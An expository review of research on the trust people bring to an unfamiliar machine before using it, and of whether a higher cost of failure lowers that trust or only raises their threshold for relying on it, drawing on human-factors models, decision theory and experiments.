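# Prior trust in machines and the effect of the cost of failure

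## What prior trust is and how it is measured

Human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment, examines trust in automation because people can rely on machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its dominant definition of trust, mentions pilots who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Such behavior depends partly on prior trust, the attitude a person has towards a machine before it has done anything. Someone boarding a driverless shuttle for the first time already expects it to work well or badly, based on hearsay, similar machines and their own temperament. Many papers call this initial trust. *Examining initial trust development and trusting intentions toward humanoid social robots*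 (Hwang, Shim and Hwang, 2026) defines it as the trust that people form before direct experience, and describes it as underexplored.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a person sits opposite a robot arm that they have never seen move. The arm clears a table of objects, including a plastic bottle and a wine glass. Whenever it reaches for one, the person can let it continue or pick the object up themselves. There was no penalty for a dropped bottle, but the penalty for a broken glass was nine points. The researchers had seen newcomers stop the arm when it reached for the glass, although it could handle everything on the table.

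The stopped arm may suggest that people come to a new machine with some level of trust in it already, but it does not establish that this level is lower when a failure would be more serious. Chen and colleagues explain that the participants did not trust the robot to succeed and were also afraid of the glass breaking, which are two different reasons to step in. Someone could put the chance of a drop at one in twenty for both the bottle and the glass and still step in only for the glass, since a dropped bottle is nothing to worry about. Their opinion of the arm would be the same in both cases, but they would let it handle only the bottle.

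### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, such as letting a robot arm carry on or acting on a program's answer without checking it. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, Lee and See argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances do not allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. People may therefore leave a machine unused even though they trust it, and presumably may keep using one they distrust if they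 have no better option.

Mayer et al. (1995), whose model of trust inside organisations many automation researchers have adopted, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. If a researcher measures trust by asking how willing people are to take a chance on the machine, then a person who will not risk the wine glass has less trust more or less by definition, and the claim that a higher cost of failure lowers trust is true by wording alone. The claim could turn out false if trust is instead an attitude about whether the machine will help.

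The word "vulnerability" also limits when trust applies. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that trust becomes relevant only when the person is unsure how the machine will perform and something depends on it. On a strict reading, the bottle does not call for trust, because nobody loses anything if it falls. Comparing a small loss with a large one therefore tests the claim better than comparing no loss with a large one.

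### Where the starting level sits

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments in 2015 and produced a widely used model that sorts the influences on trust into three layers. Boff Ferronato (2022) describes the model at length in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, a doctoral thesis that Bashir supervised. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It varies with things like age, culture and personality, and it hardly changes within a single session. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the complexity of the system, the workload and what the person thinks they stand to gain or lose. Learned trust comes from experience and has two parts. Initial learned trust is what people bring with them from the machine's reputation and from similar machines, and dynamic learned trust develops as they use this one.

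Prior trust includes everything on this map except dynamic learned trust. It combines disposition, second-hand or borrowed knowledge, and an impression of the situation before anything has happened. Lee and See expect disposition to matter most at this stage, when the situation is ambiguous and the person has little else to go on, and to matter less as experience builds up. They also divide the information that can support trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A newcomer hasn't seen the machine perform, so they have to rely on process, purpose and what they have heard, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title.

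In Hoff and Bashir's model, the cost of failure acts through perceived risk, a situational factor. Situational factors can change both trust itself and how strongly trust affects behaviour. In Mayer et al.'s model, perceived risk affects only the decision, combining with trust to determine whether a person takes a risk. The wine glass could then change what the person does without changing their trust. Both models allow reliance to fall as the cost rises, so researchers cannot distinguish them just by recording who stopped the arm. They also need to measure trust separately from that decision.

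Researchers differ in how they treat situational trust. *More Than a Feeling* (2021), a paper on human-robot interaction, uses propensity to trust, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust, but has no situational layer. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) includes one but ties it to particular moments on the road, such as overtaking, when the machine is already operating. Neither approach clearly covers a person who knows the consequences of a failure but has not yet seen the machine do anything.

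### Severity and probability

The word "risk" can be confusing because it covers both the probability of a bad outcome and its severity. Situational risk is the product of the two. Suppose the arm drops one glass in ten and breaking a glass loses nine points. The expected loss from breakage is then 0.9 points per attempt. Doubling either the drop rate or the points lost per glass raises the expected loss to 1.8. Someone who is deciding whether to step in, and who cares only about average losses, should treat the two changes the same way. Someone judging the arm should trust it less if it drops glasses more often, but not if the glasses become more valuable, because their value doesn't affect how well the arm grips.

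In many experiments, researchers raise "risk" without specifying whether they changed the probability of a bad outcome or its severity. Kohn and colleagues list some ways researchers have created stakes: a performance bonus for running a simulated pasteurisation plant, the health of a patient, and the chance of a simulated attack on a convoy whose route a computer helps to plan. A larger bonus changes only the severity. The convoy example is less clear, because if the instructions call one route more dangerous, participants may conclude that an attack is more likely, that it would do more damage, or that the planning aid will make more mistakes in those conditions. Theoretical writing also blurs the distinction. Boff Ferronato defines risk as the degree of uncertainty attached to an outcome, but later uses severity to call a surgical robot riskier than cruise control, because a faulty cruise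 control might earn the driver a speeding ticket, while a faulty robotic arm could harm a patient in open-heart surgery.

The opening case has this flaw as well. A wine glass is thin and top-heavy, so a newcomer might reasonably expect the arm to drop it more often than a bottle. They would then trust the arm less with the glass for a reason unrelated to its value. A cleaner experiment would use the same object throughout and change only the cost of breaking it.

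Asking people how risky the situation feels doesn't help much either. In *Trust in Online Technology* (2009), participants had to depend on a software agent to complete a task on a website, and perceived risk correlated strongly and negatively with trust and with how able they thought the software was. But people who doubt a program will probably report that doubt as risk, which would produce the correlation even if the stakes had no effect on trust.

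### Questionnaires, stated probabilities and first decisions

Most researchers measure trust by questionnaire, and the most popular is a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), the technical report behind the scale, describes how it was developed. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words according to whether they had to do with trust. After the researchers removed some words and added others, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Participants in a last study judged how similar the words were to one another, and clusters of similar words became the twelve items. No one in these studies rated a machine that they had used or were about to use. The ratings for trust and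 for distrust had strong negative correlations, around −0.95, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of such instruments at George Mason University, object in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that participants judged single words while the finished scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019) that the scale pushes ratings upwards. Researchers could therefore easily mistake a high rating before first use for prior trust in machines when some of it may come from the questionnaire.

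Other questionnaires contain items that a newcomer cannot really answer. Körber's nineteen-item questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the statement "The system state was always clear to me", which makes sense only to someone who has used the system. It also includes "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", which is about machines in general. Chen and colleagues asked participants, before the robot had moved, to what extent its behaviour could be predicted from moment to moment. People will give a rating, but it is hard to say what it means.

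*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention, which is a worse fault when studying the cost of failure. People should agree less with an item like "I would rely on this system" when more is at stake, even if their opinion of the system is unchanged. If the researcher averages that item with the rest, the overall score falls and trust appears to have fallen.

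Propensity scales avoid some of this because they concern automation in general and people can fill them in at any time. But because they are general, they cannot show whether people initially trust a particular machine in a particular job less when failure has worse consequences. It is also uncertain how well they predict behaviour. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who measured people's general readiness to be complacent about automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and people who scored low caught 18.7 per cent, although one would expect the high scorers to catch fewer.

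These instruments tend not to measure prior trust in a given machine. Kohn and colleagues recommend measuring propensity to trust before the interaction and trust itself during or after it. They also recommend measuring perceived risk beforehand, but list no measure for it.

A researcher can also ask for a probability, such as how many of a hundred glasses the arm will carry safely. The cost of a breakage should not affect the answer, so if the number drops when only the cost has gone up, the cost has changed what people believe about the machine. The number does not capture other parts of the attitude, such as how the person feels about depending on the machine, or how firmly they hold the estimate. An answer of "eighty" may come from long experience with similar robots or from a guess. People also do not always act on the figure they give. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple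 averaging strategy* (2024) describes work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar mismatch among people who answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and named it the "trust reliance paradox".

The remaining method is to observe a person's first decision about whether to rely on the machine. The person has to act and may bear the consequences, but the method yields only one observation per person, usually a yes or a no. The same answer can also come from opposite attitudes. One participant might stop the arm because they expect it to fumble, while another stops it to protect a glass they value, even though they think it would almost certainly succeed. The second participant has a very high reliance threshold, which is the lowest chance of success at which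 they consider it worth letting the machine act. The decision must also be the person's first, because someone who has watched the arm carry off the bottle has already seen it work when they decide about the glass. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends pairing questionnaires with behaviour. This is sensible here because if a higher cost of failure leads people to refuse but their stated probability of success stays the same, the change is in their reliance threshold.

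### A strict test

To test directly whether the cost of failure lowers prior trust, a researcher has to vary the cost without giving participants any reason to think the chance of failure has changed. The researcher also has to measure trust before participants do any practice trials or get feedback on the machine's performance. Chen and colleagues measured trust early enough, since they took a rating before the robot had moved. But every participant had seen the same table of payoffs, so the rating cannot show how a different cost would have affected it.

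Many experiments measure trust too late to capture prior trust. Participants usually need to learn the task, and it is convenient to train them with the machine running and give them the questionnaire afterwards. Their ratings then partly reflect how the machine performed. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust rose during people's first drive in an automated car, so even a short, uneventful session can change the rating.

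Training can also shrink or widen the difference in ratings between low-stakes and high-stakes groups. If both groups watch the machine succeed at the same twenty practice trials, their ratings will tend to converge, which may hide a difference that was there at the start. If the groups practise with the stakes already in force, the people with more to lose may check the machine's work more closely, catch more of its mistakes, and rate it lower because of them.

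## What theory says the cost of failure should change

Someone deciding whether to let a machine act has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. According to decision theory, the mathematical study of choices with uncertain results, a higher cost of failure should make that person rely on the machine less, but should not change their opinion of it. People may instead rely on the machine even less than the theory recommends, or think worse of it only because more depends on it, and psychologists have several explanations for why that could happen.

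### The reliance threshold

Suppose an operator thinks a machine will succeed with probability p. Success brings a gain G and failure brings a loss L. The operator could also leave the machine off and do something safe instead, and this option is worth zero. Over many attempts the machine earns G on a share p of occasions and loses L on the rest, so the average result of relying on it is

pG − (1 − p)L.

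Relying makes sense when this is at least zero, which means that pG must be at least (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) ≥ L, and dividing by G + L gives

p ≥ L/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If a success earns one point and a failure loses one point, the threshold is 0.5. If a failure loses nine points, it is 0.9. An operator who estimates the machine's chance of success at 0.8 should therefore use it when a failure loses one point but not when a failure loses nine, even though the estimate is the same in both cases.

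The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so doubling both the penalty for failure and the reward for success gives people no new reason to refuse. A single operator should switch from relying on the machine to refusing it at one level of loss. For an operator who estimates the chance of success at 0.8 and stands to gain one, that level is four. Raising the loss from five to fifty should make no difference, because this operator would refuse at either level. Reliance falls smoothly only across a group of people whose estimates differ.

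If the safe option is worth S instead of nothing, the threshold becomes (S + L)/(G + L), so a good fallback makes people more demanding. With a gain and a loss of one point each, a fallback worth half a point raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

The arithmetic so far gives a lost point the same weight as a gained one. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gives reasons to doubt that people do the same. Its theory includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights, which can differ from the probabilities a person would state. If losing a point feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, a failure that loses nine points feels like one that loses eighteen, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. Someone who puts the machine's chance of success at 0.92 would then refuse it, even though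 a person with the same estimate but no loss aversion would accept it.

### When the person can fail as well

Often there is no safe option. A radiologist who ignores a diagnostic program may misread the scan. Let q be the person's own chance of success, and suppose that their failures cost the same as the machine's and their successes are worth the same. The machine is the better choice when

pG − (1 − p)L > qG − (1 − q)L.

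Subtracting one side from the other leaves (p − q)(G + L) > 0, which is true whenever p is greater than q. The operator should therefore pick whichever of the two is less likely to fail, whatever the cost of failure.

The cost of failure still determines how much a wrong choice matters. If the machine succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the person 85 per cent, and a success earns one point, choosing the machine gains an extra half a point on average when a failure loses nine points, and an extra five when it loses ninety-nine. People who take over from a better machine because the job is important are making the mistake when it does the most harm.

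*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes a measure that compares the risk of automation, defined as the share of tasks that fail while the automation is on, with the risk of manual control, defined as the share that fail while the person is in charge. Counting failures is enough as long as they are equally bad. If the machine fails rarely but disastrously, and the person fails often but mildly, the comparison also has to include how much is lost in each failure.

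The cost of failure may also affect q, the person's own success rate. A person may concentrate harder when a mistake would be serious, and if that raises their success rate from 85 to 95 per cent, they have good reason to take over from a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Pressure could also make them perform worse. In either case, their reliance on the machine would change with the cost for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the machine.

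### When the person can check

An operator who can inspect the machine's output before acting on it does not have to choose between blind acceptance and refusal. Suppose a check costs c, in time or effort, and catches every error. The operator who checks pays c every time but never suffers the loss. The operator who accepts without checking saves c but loses L on a share 1 − p of occasions. Checking is worth it when

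(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a machine succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a check that catches every error costs one point. If an error costs ten points, the expected loss from accepting the machine's output unchecked is half a point, so the operator should not check. If an error costs a hundred points, the expected loss is five points, so the operator should check. Checking becomes worthwhile when an error costs more than twenty points, or more than forty if the check catches only half the errors.

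In this example, a higher cost need not make anyone stop using the machine. If each success is worth ten points, accepting without a check yields nine points on average when an error costs ten, and checking yields eight and a half when an error costs a hundred. Both are much better than leaving the machine off. A researcher who records how often people use the machine would therefore see no effect of cost, while one who counts only unchecked acceptance would see a sharp drop in reliance. Mayer et al. favor the second measure, since they treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk and recommend scoring it in reverse.

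People's standards for what counts as knowledge seem to rise with the stakes too. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) found that participants were more sceptical when the stakes were higher, and less willing to grant "lazy knowledge", the idea that someone can know a thing without checking it. An operator might similarly put a machine's chance of success at 0.95 whatever the stakes, yet say "I know I can count on it" only when they are low.

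### Trust set against perceived risk

Psychological models often separate trust from the decision to take a risk in a similar way, but without the algebra. Mayer et al. propose that people take a risk when their trust in someone exceeds the risk they see in the situation. In their model, perceived risk affects the decision but not the trust. It consists of beliefs about gains and losses, apart from any considerations about the other party. A supervisor may therefore give an employee a minor account but keep a major one, while trusting the employee the same amount in both cases.

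Mayer et al. give no common scale for comparing trust with risk. The reliance threshold provides one, because p and L/(G + L) are both probabilities, but it reduces trust to an estimate of success. For Mayer et al., trust also depends on whether the other party means well and keeps to acceptable principles.

In their model, circumstances can still affect trust, because perceived ability is specific to a task. The question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A task with a higher cost of failure may also be harder, as with the wine glass, and trust can then fall for a good reason. A higher cost of failure can also be a reason for more trust. The makers of a surgical robot have presumably tested it more thoroughly than the makers of a robotic lawnmower, and a newcomer who knows this might start out trusting the surgical robot more.

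*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines this model with Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. It proposes that people weigh this attitude, called perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk, and that the result is a willingness to depend on the machine. In the paper's main example, a driver decides whether to follow a navigation system off the interstate. Perceived risk is what the driver expects from staying on the usual route, so both options can go wrong.

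But Wisniewski and colleagues describe perceived trustworthiness as a spread of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a consequence. The consequences depend on the driver's goal. Being late for a very important meeting is worse than being late on the day before a long weekend. So on their account, the driver sees the navigation system as less trustworthy when the meeting matters more, even if a late arrival seems just as likely. The cost of failure then lowers trust by definition, which is the same difficulty that arises if trust means a willingness to take risks.

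Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) divide perceived risk in automation into two kinds. Perceived situational risk is the danger someone sees in the circumstances, and perceived relational risk is the danger they see in depending on this machine. In the small body of research they reviewed, perceived situational risk affected behavioural trust, meaning what people did with the automation, while perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust. Their model also includes a person's general readiness to take risks, so two people who agree about the machine and the danger may still act differently.

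Situational risk fits easily into the threshold account, because a driver can think a road is dangerous and still think well of the car. Relational risk is harder to fit in, because people who doubt a machine will probably report that doubt as risk.

Some evidence suggests that the situation can affect beliefs as well as decisions. In the driving study *No Risk No Trust* (2019), participants rated both the automation's reliability and their trust in it highest in low-risk situations. If the cost of failure contributed to this, the threshold account cannot explain it, because that account treats p and L as independent.

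### Severity and judged probability

Psychologists have long suspected that people's judgment of how likely an outcome is depends on how bad it would be. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people who are unsure of a quantity consider which error would hurt more, and lean away from it. When a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer, a patient who underestimates the probability may neglect check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has some unnecessary appointments. In an experiment by Weber and Hilton, people took the phrase to mean a higher probability for skin cancer than for an upset stomach, provided they thought they were equally likely to get either.

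The same leaning appears where nobody's health is at risk. Birnbaum and Stegner asked people to judge the true value of a used car after seeing several estimates. Participants acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller to the high ones. Weber illustrates their model with a mechanic who values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle who values it at $1,800. If the mechanic's opinion carries 70 per cent of the weight, the average is $2,150. Given the same information, a buyer worried about overpaying might adjust this to $2,025, and a seller worried about undercharging might adjust it to $2,275.

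An operator who overestimates a machine's chances of success may suffer an accident, but underestimating them usually only means extra work. Operators' estimates should therefore fall as the possible accident gets worse. On Weber's account, people should not lean either way if both errors are equally bad, and they should overestimate the machine's chances if refusing it would be the greater disaster. For example, someone trapped in a burning building, with a rescue robot as the only way out, has good reason to be optimistic about the robot.

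Vague phrases like "slight chance" are a weak test because people interpret them according to the topic, and those who interpret them differently may still hold the same beliefs about the world. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided such phrases. They showed participants a grid of more than 2,000 cells representing apple trees in an orchard, coloured to show whether the apples were good or bad. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking an apple at random, would pick a bad one. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other read that they were only sour. Both groups saw the same grids, which had too many cells to count in a reasonable time.

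Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were deadly. The effect appeared in the original experiment and in two repetitions, one with new colours and proportions, but it was small and shrank each time. Severity accounted for about 9 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in answers in the original experiment, 4 per cent in the first repetition and 2 per cent in the second.

Harris and colleagues then made all the apples deadly and varied whether the estimate could make any difference. Some participants read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. Others read that he would use their estimate to help decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of its own. The second group gave higher estimates, except when nearly all the apples were poisonous and there was little room to go higher. In the last experiment, participants estimated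 the chance that debris from training flights would fall on a town or on wasteland. They gave higher estimates for the town when the air force wanted the estimates to choose a site, but not when it had no other site to choose. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test of whether having a choice changed the effect of severity was not significant, and the conclusion rests on comparisons planned in advance.

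The experiments suggest that severity leads people to exaggerate the probability of a danger when someone is about to act on their estimate, but does not distort their sense of probability in general. A newcomer deciding whether to switch on a machine is about to act on their own estimate, and without a grid to look at, they have far more room to exaggerate. But nobody in these experiments judged a machine, and the stories were about imaginary strangers.

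The results also make it harder to use stated probabilities as a measure of trust. If an operator's estimate falls as the cost of failure rises, they may think worse of the machine, or they may be adding a safety margin. Such a margin is sensible in a warning to someone else, but if the operator then compares the lowered estimate with the reliance threshold, the cost is counted twice, because the threshold already includes it. Suppose an operator's honest estimate is 0.93, a success gains one point and a failure loses nine. The threshold is 0.9, so they should use the machine. If they first lower the estimate to 0.88 to allow for the cost of failure, they will decide not to use it.

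### Dread

Another explanation relies on fear more than calculation. *Toward an Integrated Assessment of Risk Perceptions* credits Fischhoff and colleagues with finding, in 1978, that people perceive risk along several dimensions. One is dread, which reflects how severe the consequences tend to be, and another is how much people know about the risk. A machine that nobody has seen working, in a job where it could kill someone, would be both dreaded and unfamiliar.

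Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotion leads people to neglect probability. People who fear a catastrophe think about how bad it would be rather than how unlikely it usually is, and so exaggerate the benefits of guarding against it. This claim differs from Weber's. A frightened operator may know that the machine almost never fails, and say so when asked, yet give that fact no weight when deciding.

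Probability neglect should affect which machines people accept. Suppose a success earns one point and a failure loses five hundred, so that using a machine is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 99.8 per cent of the time. An operator who weighs the odds would refuse a machine that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and accept one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, while an operator ruled by dread would refuse both.

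Feelings might also lower trust itself. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes earlier research in which anxiety and discomfort lowered trust more than confidence raised it. But much of that research concerned things like computer warnings, and the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to automated driving. According to *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), researchers have measured perceived risk in driving by asking about feelings of safety, worry, the estimated probability of a crash and concern about injury. A single score that combines these answers cannot show whether people became more afraid or came to expect more crashes.

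The evidence that emotion shifts probability estimates is poor. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having something at stake arouses people, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the results, and their analysis of the pooled data favoured no effect. Fear alone also does not explain why estimates in the story of the orchard with the fence were higher when the farmer still had a decision to make, because the daughter faced the same deadly apples in both versions. None of this counts against probability neglect, which concerns how people use an estimate once they have it.

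### Unknown odds

A newcomer and an experienced technician may give the same estimate of a machine's success rate for very different reasons. Suppose the technician has watched the machine complete 920 of 1,000 jobs, while the newcomer has never seen it run and thinks the rate could be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.99. If both give 0.92 as their single best estimate, the threshold rule gives the same result for both in a single decision about whether to rely on the machine.

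People often treat such cases differently. Many would rather bet on a draw from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In its most cautious form, a person acts as though the worst plausible figure were the true one. At a threshold of 0.9, the newcomer would then refuse the machine because it might succeed only 85 per cent of the time, while the technician would use it.

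Ambiguity changes the decision only at some costs of failure. If a failure costs as much as a success is worth, the threshold is 0.5, well below any reliability the newcomer considers possible, and both people use the machine. If a failure costs ninety-nine times as much, the threshold is 0.99 and both refuse. They decide differently only when the threshold falls inside the newcomer's range. So ambiguity aversion predicts that, over some range of costs, a higher cost will deter people who have never seen the machine work more than it deters people who have, even if both groups give the same estimate of its reliability.

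The estimate may also shift. Weber draws on a model by Einhorn and Hogarth in which people start from a best guess and adjust it by imagining other values it could take. The worse the outcome, the more values they imagine on the dangerous side. A newcomer has little to limit what they imagine, so they might adjust a long way.

But hope can work the same way. An attractive outcome seems more likely to people, so a newcomer who is excited about what a machine could do may lean towards it. Weber also cites evidence from Lopes that some people seek security and give most weight to the worst outcomes, while others focus on what they might gain. The alternative to the machine may also be just as uncertain. Someone who has never parked a large van knows their own chance of success no better than the parking system's, so an aversion to unknown odds gives them no reason to prefer their own driving.

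### Blame

The person who decides to use a machine may have to answer for the result. Mayer et al. describe a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account and "risks repercussions" if the employee mishandles it. The example is about people, and it does not show that the supervisor would suffer more than if they had mishandled the account themselves. But if delegating does attract extra blame, an operator loses more from a machine's failure than from making the same mistake themselves.

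A penalty for having trusted a machine can make reliance depend on the cost of failure even when both the machine and the person can fail. Suppose the machine succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the person 90 per cent, and that a success earns one point and a failure loses nine. The machine then averages half a point and the person zero. Now add a penalty that the operator incurs only when the operator has trusted the machine and it fails. Since the machine fails one time in twenty, a penalty of more than ten points makes the person the better choice for the operator, although the machine still fails half as often. If people punish delegation more harshly after serious accidents than after trivial ones, reliance will fall as the cost of failure rises, even among operators who know that the machine is better.

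Blame could also give operators a reason to follow the machine. An operator who followed an approved system may be able to say that anyone would have done the same, while one who overruled it has to explain why. Which effect applies probably depends on the workplace and on whether using the machine is still unusual there.

### When caution becomes bias

Wisniewski and colleagues judge a decision about whether to use a machine by comparing the actual prospects with and without it. They call refusing a machine that the person should have used inappropriate distrust, and using one that the person should have refused inappropriate trust. They point out that people can make these errors even when they judge the machine's trustworthiness accurately, because they may misjudge the alternative or be averse to risk.

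That standard suits an engineer who knows the true figures, but it is harsh on a newcomer. Suppose a machine succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and a newcomer who has heard mixed reports puts the figure at 80 per cent. With one point to gain from a success and nine to lose from a failure, the newcomer refuses to use it. The refusal is a mistake, though a sound decision given what they believed. The cost of failure did not cause the error in their estimate, which would be just as wrong if a failure lost only one point.

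The word "bias" is more useful here if it is kept for two effects that the cost of failure might have. The cost might lower a person's estimate of how well the machine works when it carries no information about that. Or it might lead them to refuse a machine that they ought to use, given their own estimate and how they value the outcomes. It is not bias to raise one's threshold for using a machine, to check it more often, or to trust it less with a task that really is harder. An operator who takes over from a machine that they know to be better than themselves is biased if failures are equally bad whoever is in control, but may be rational if the blame would differ. In that case the problem lies with whoever assigns the blame, and the patient or passenger may be harmed as a result.

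Loss aversion and ambiguity aversion are harder to classify. A person who truly minds a loss twice as much as an equal gain is not mistaken to act on that preference with their own money. But the same attitude in someone who makes thousands of small decisions for a hospital would leave the hospital much worse off, because gains and losses average out over that many decisions and the plain formula gives the best total. Whether the behaviour is an error therefore depends on whose interests the operator is supposed to serve.

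To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs to know how likely each person thinks the machine is to succeed, how likely they think they are to succeed themselves if they could do the job instead, and what a success, a failure and a check are worth to them. The researcher can then offer machines with different stated success rates and find the rate at which people start to accept. If a success gains one point and a failure loses nine, people who follow the threshold should start at about 0.9. Loss aversion is a plausible explanation if they hold out for 0.95, and dread is if they refuse even 0.999. To test for blame, the researcher can keep some decisions private and leave others open to criticism. To test for ambiguity, the researcher can compare how people respond to a success rate given as a precise figure and the same rate given as a range.

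If the estimates themselves fall as the cost rises, researchers still have to tell whether people think less of the machine or are adding a safety margin. The orchard experiments suggest a way to do this. Researchers can ask some people for an estimate that will decide whether the machine runs, and others for an estimate after that decision is final. A safety margin should disappear when the estimate can no longer affect the decision, but a real loss of confidence in the machine should remain.

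## Experiments on the trust people bring with them

To apply the reliance threshold, an operator must estimate how often the machine will succeed, but a newcomer has no record to base the estimate on. Psychologists have looked for the source of that estimate mainly in people's general tendency to trust machines. In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), Merritt and Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automatic screener. The students answered the same six questions about trust early and late in the study, and the two sets of answers related differently to the researchers' other measures. Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the questions measure a disposition when people have no experience of the machine, and a judgement of its record once they do.

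The students' perceptions of the screener accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in trust, beyond what its actual characteristics explained. That figure probably overstates how much perceptions cause trust, because each student rated both, and someone who likes a machine will tend to rate it favourably on everything. Kraus et al. cite the experiment to support the claim that people's first assessment of a new technology is vague and unstable, and changes quickly when new information arrives.

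If people's propensity to trust machines matters most when they know least about a machine, it should predict their first rating of it better than their last. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, people rated an automated system before and after working with it. Those with a higher propensity to trust machines gave higher ratings on average, but the study found no difference between the effect of propensity on the early rating and its effect on the late one. One session may be too short for the effect to fade, and a small difference could have gone undetected. Trust also fell over the session, which suggests that people had expected more from the system than they got.

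Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found a similar fall in trust in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used a decision aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might go wrong.

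Two different starting points could produce this pattern. The students may have expected the aid to make hardly any errors, so that even a few shocked them. Or they may have had a moderately good opinion of it but held that opinion very loosely, so that slight evidence of any kind would have changed their minds. A single favourable initial rating fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how reliable the person thinks the aid is and how far one success or failure would change that estimate.

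### Stated beliefs about an AI system

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked for both. They recruited 240 American adults online to work with an AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors in sentences, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, and the order of the tasks varied randomly between people.

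Participants first filled in a questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation. Before the first round of a task, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next answer right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rated their confidence in their own ability. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer next to the AI's and estimated the AI's chances again.

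People with a higher propensity to trust gave higher first estimates, by 8.43 points (standard error 1.44) for each additional point on the five-point propensity scale. The difference fell only to 7.29 points when the researchers controlled for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking hard. AI literacy had its own association with first estimates, which were 2.27 points higher for each additional point on the literacy scale, so people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were, if anything, more optimistic about it.

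A difference of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose a person who scores 2 for propensity puts the AI's chance of success at 65 per cent. A person who scores 4 would put it at about 82 per cent. If a success gains one point, a failure loses three and doing nothing scores zero, the reliance threshold is 75 per cent, so only the second person should use the AI. At a threshold of 50 per cent, both should. Disposition therefore affects reliance only when the cost of failure puts the threshold between people's estimates.

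The 8.43 points do not measure prior trust alone, because the analysis pooled three estimates from each person, 720 in all, and people gave two of the three after ten or twenty rounds with the same AI on something else. Only the estimate before the first task meets the strict definition of prior trust. The association is also a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people a disposition. Biswas and colleagues did not vary the cost of failure, so the experiment cannot show whether a trusting disposition matters more or less when mistakes are serious.

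#### From one task to the next

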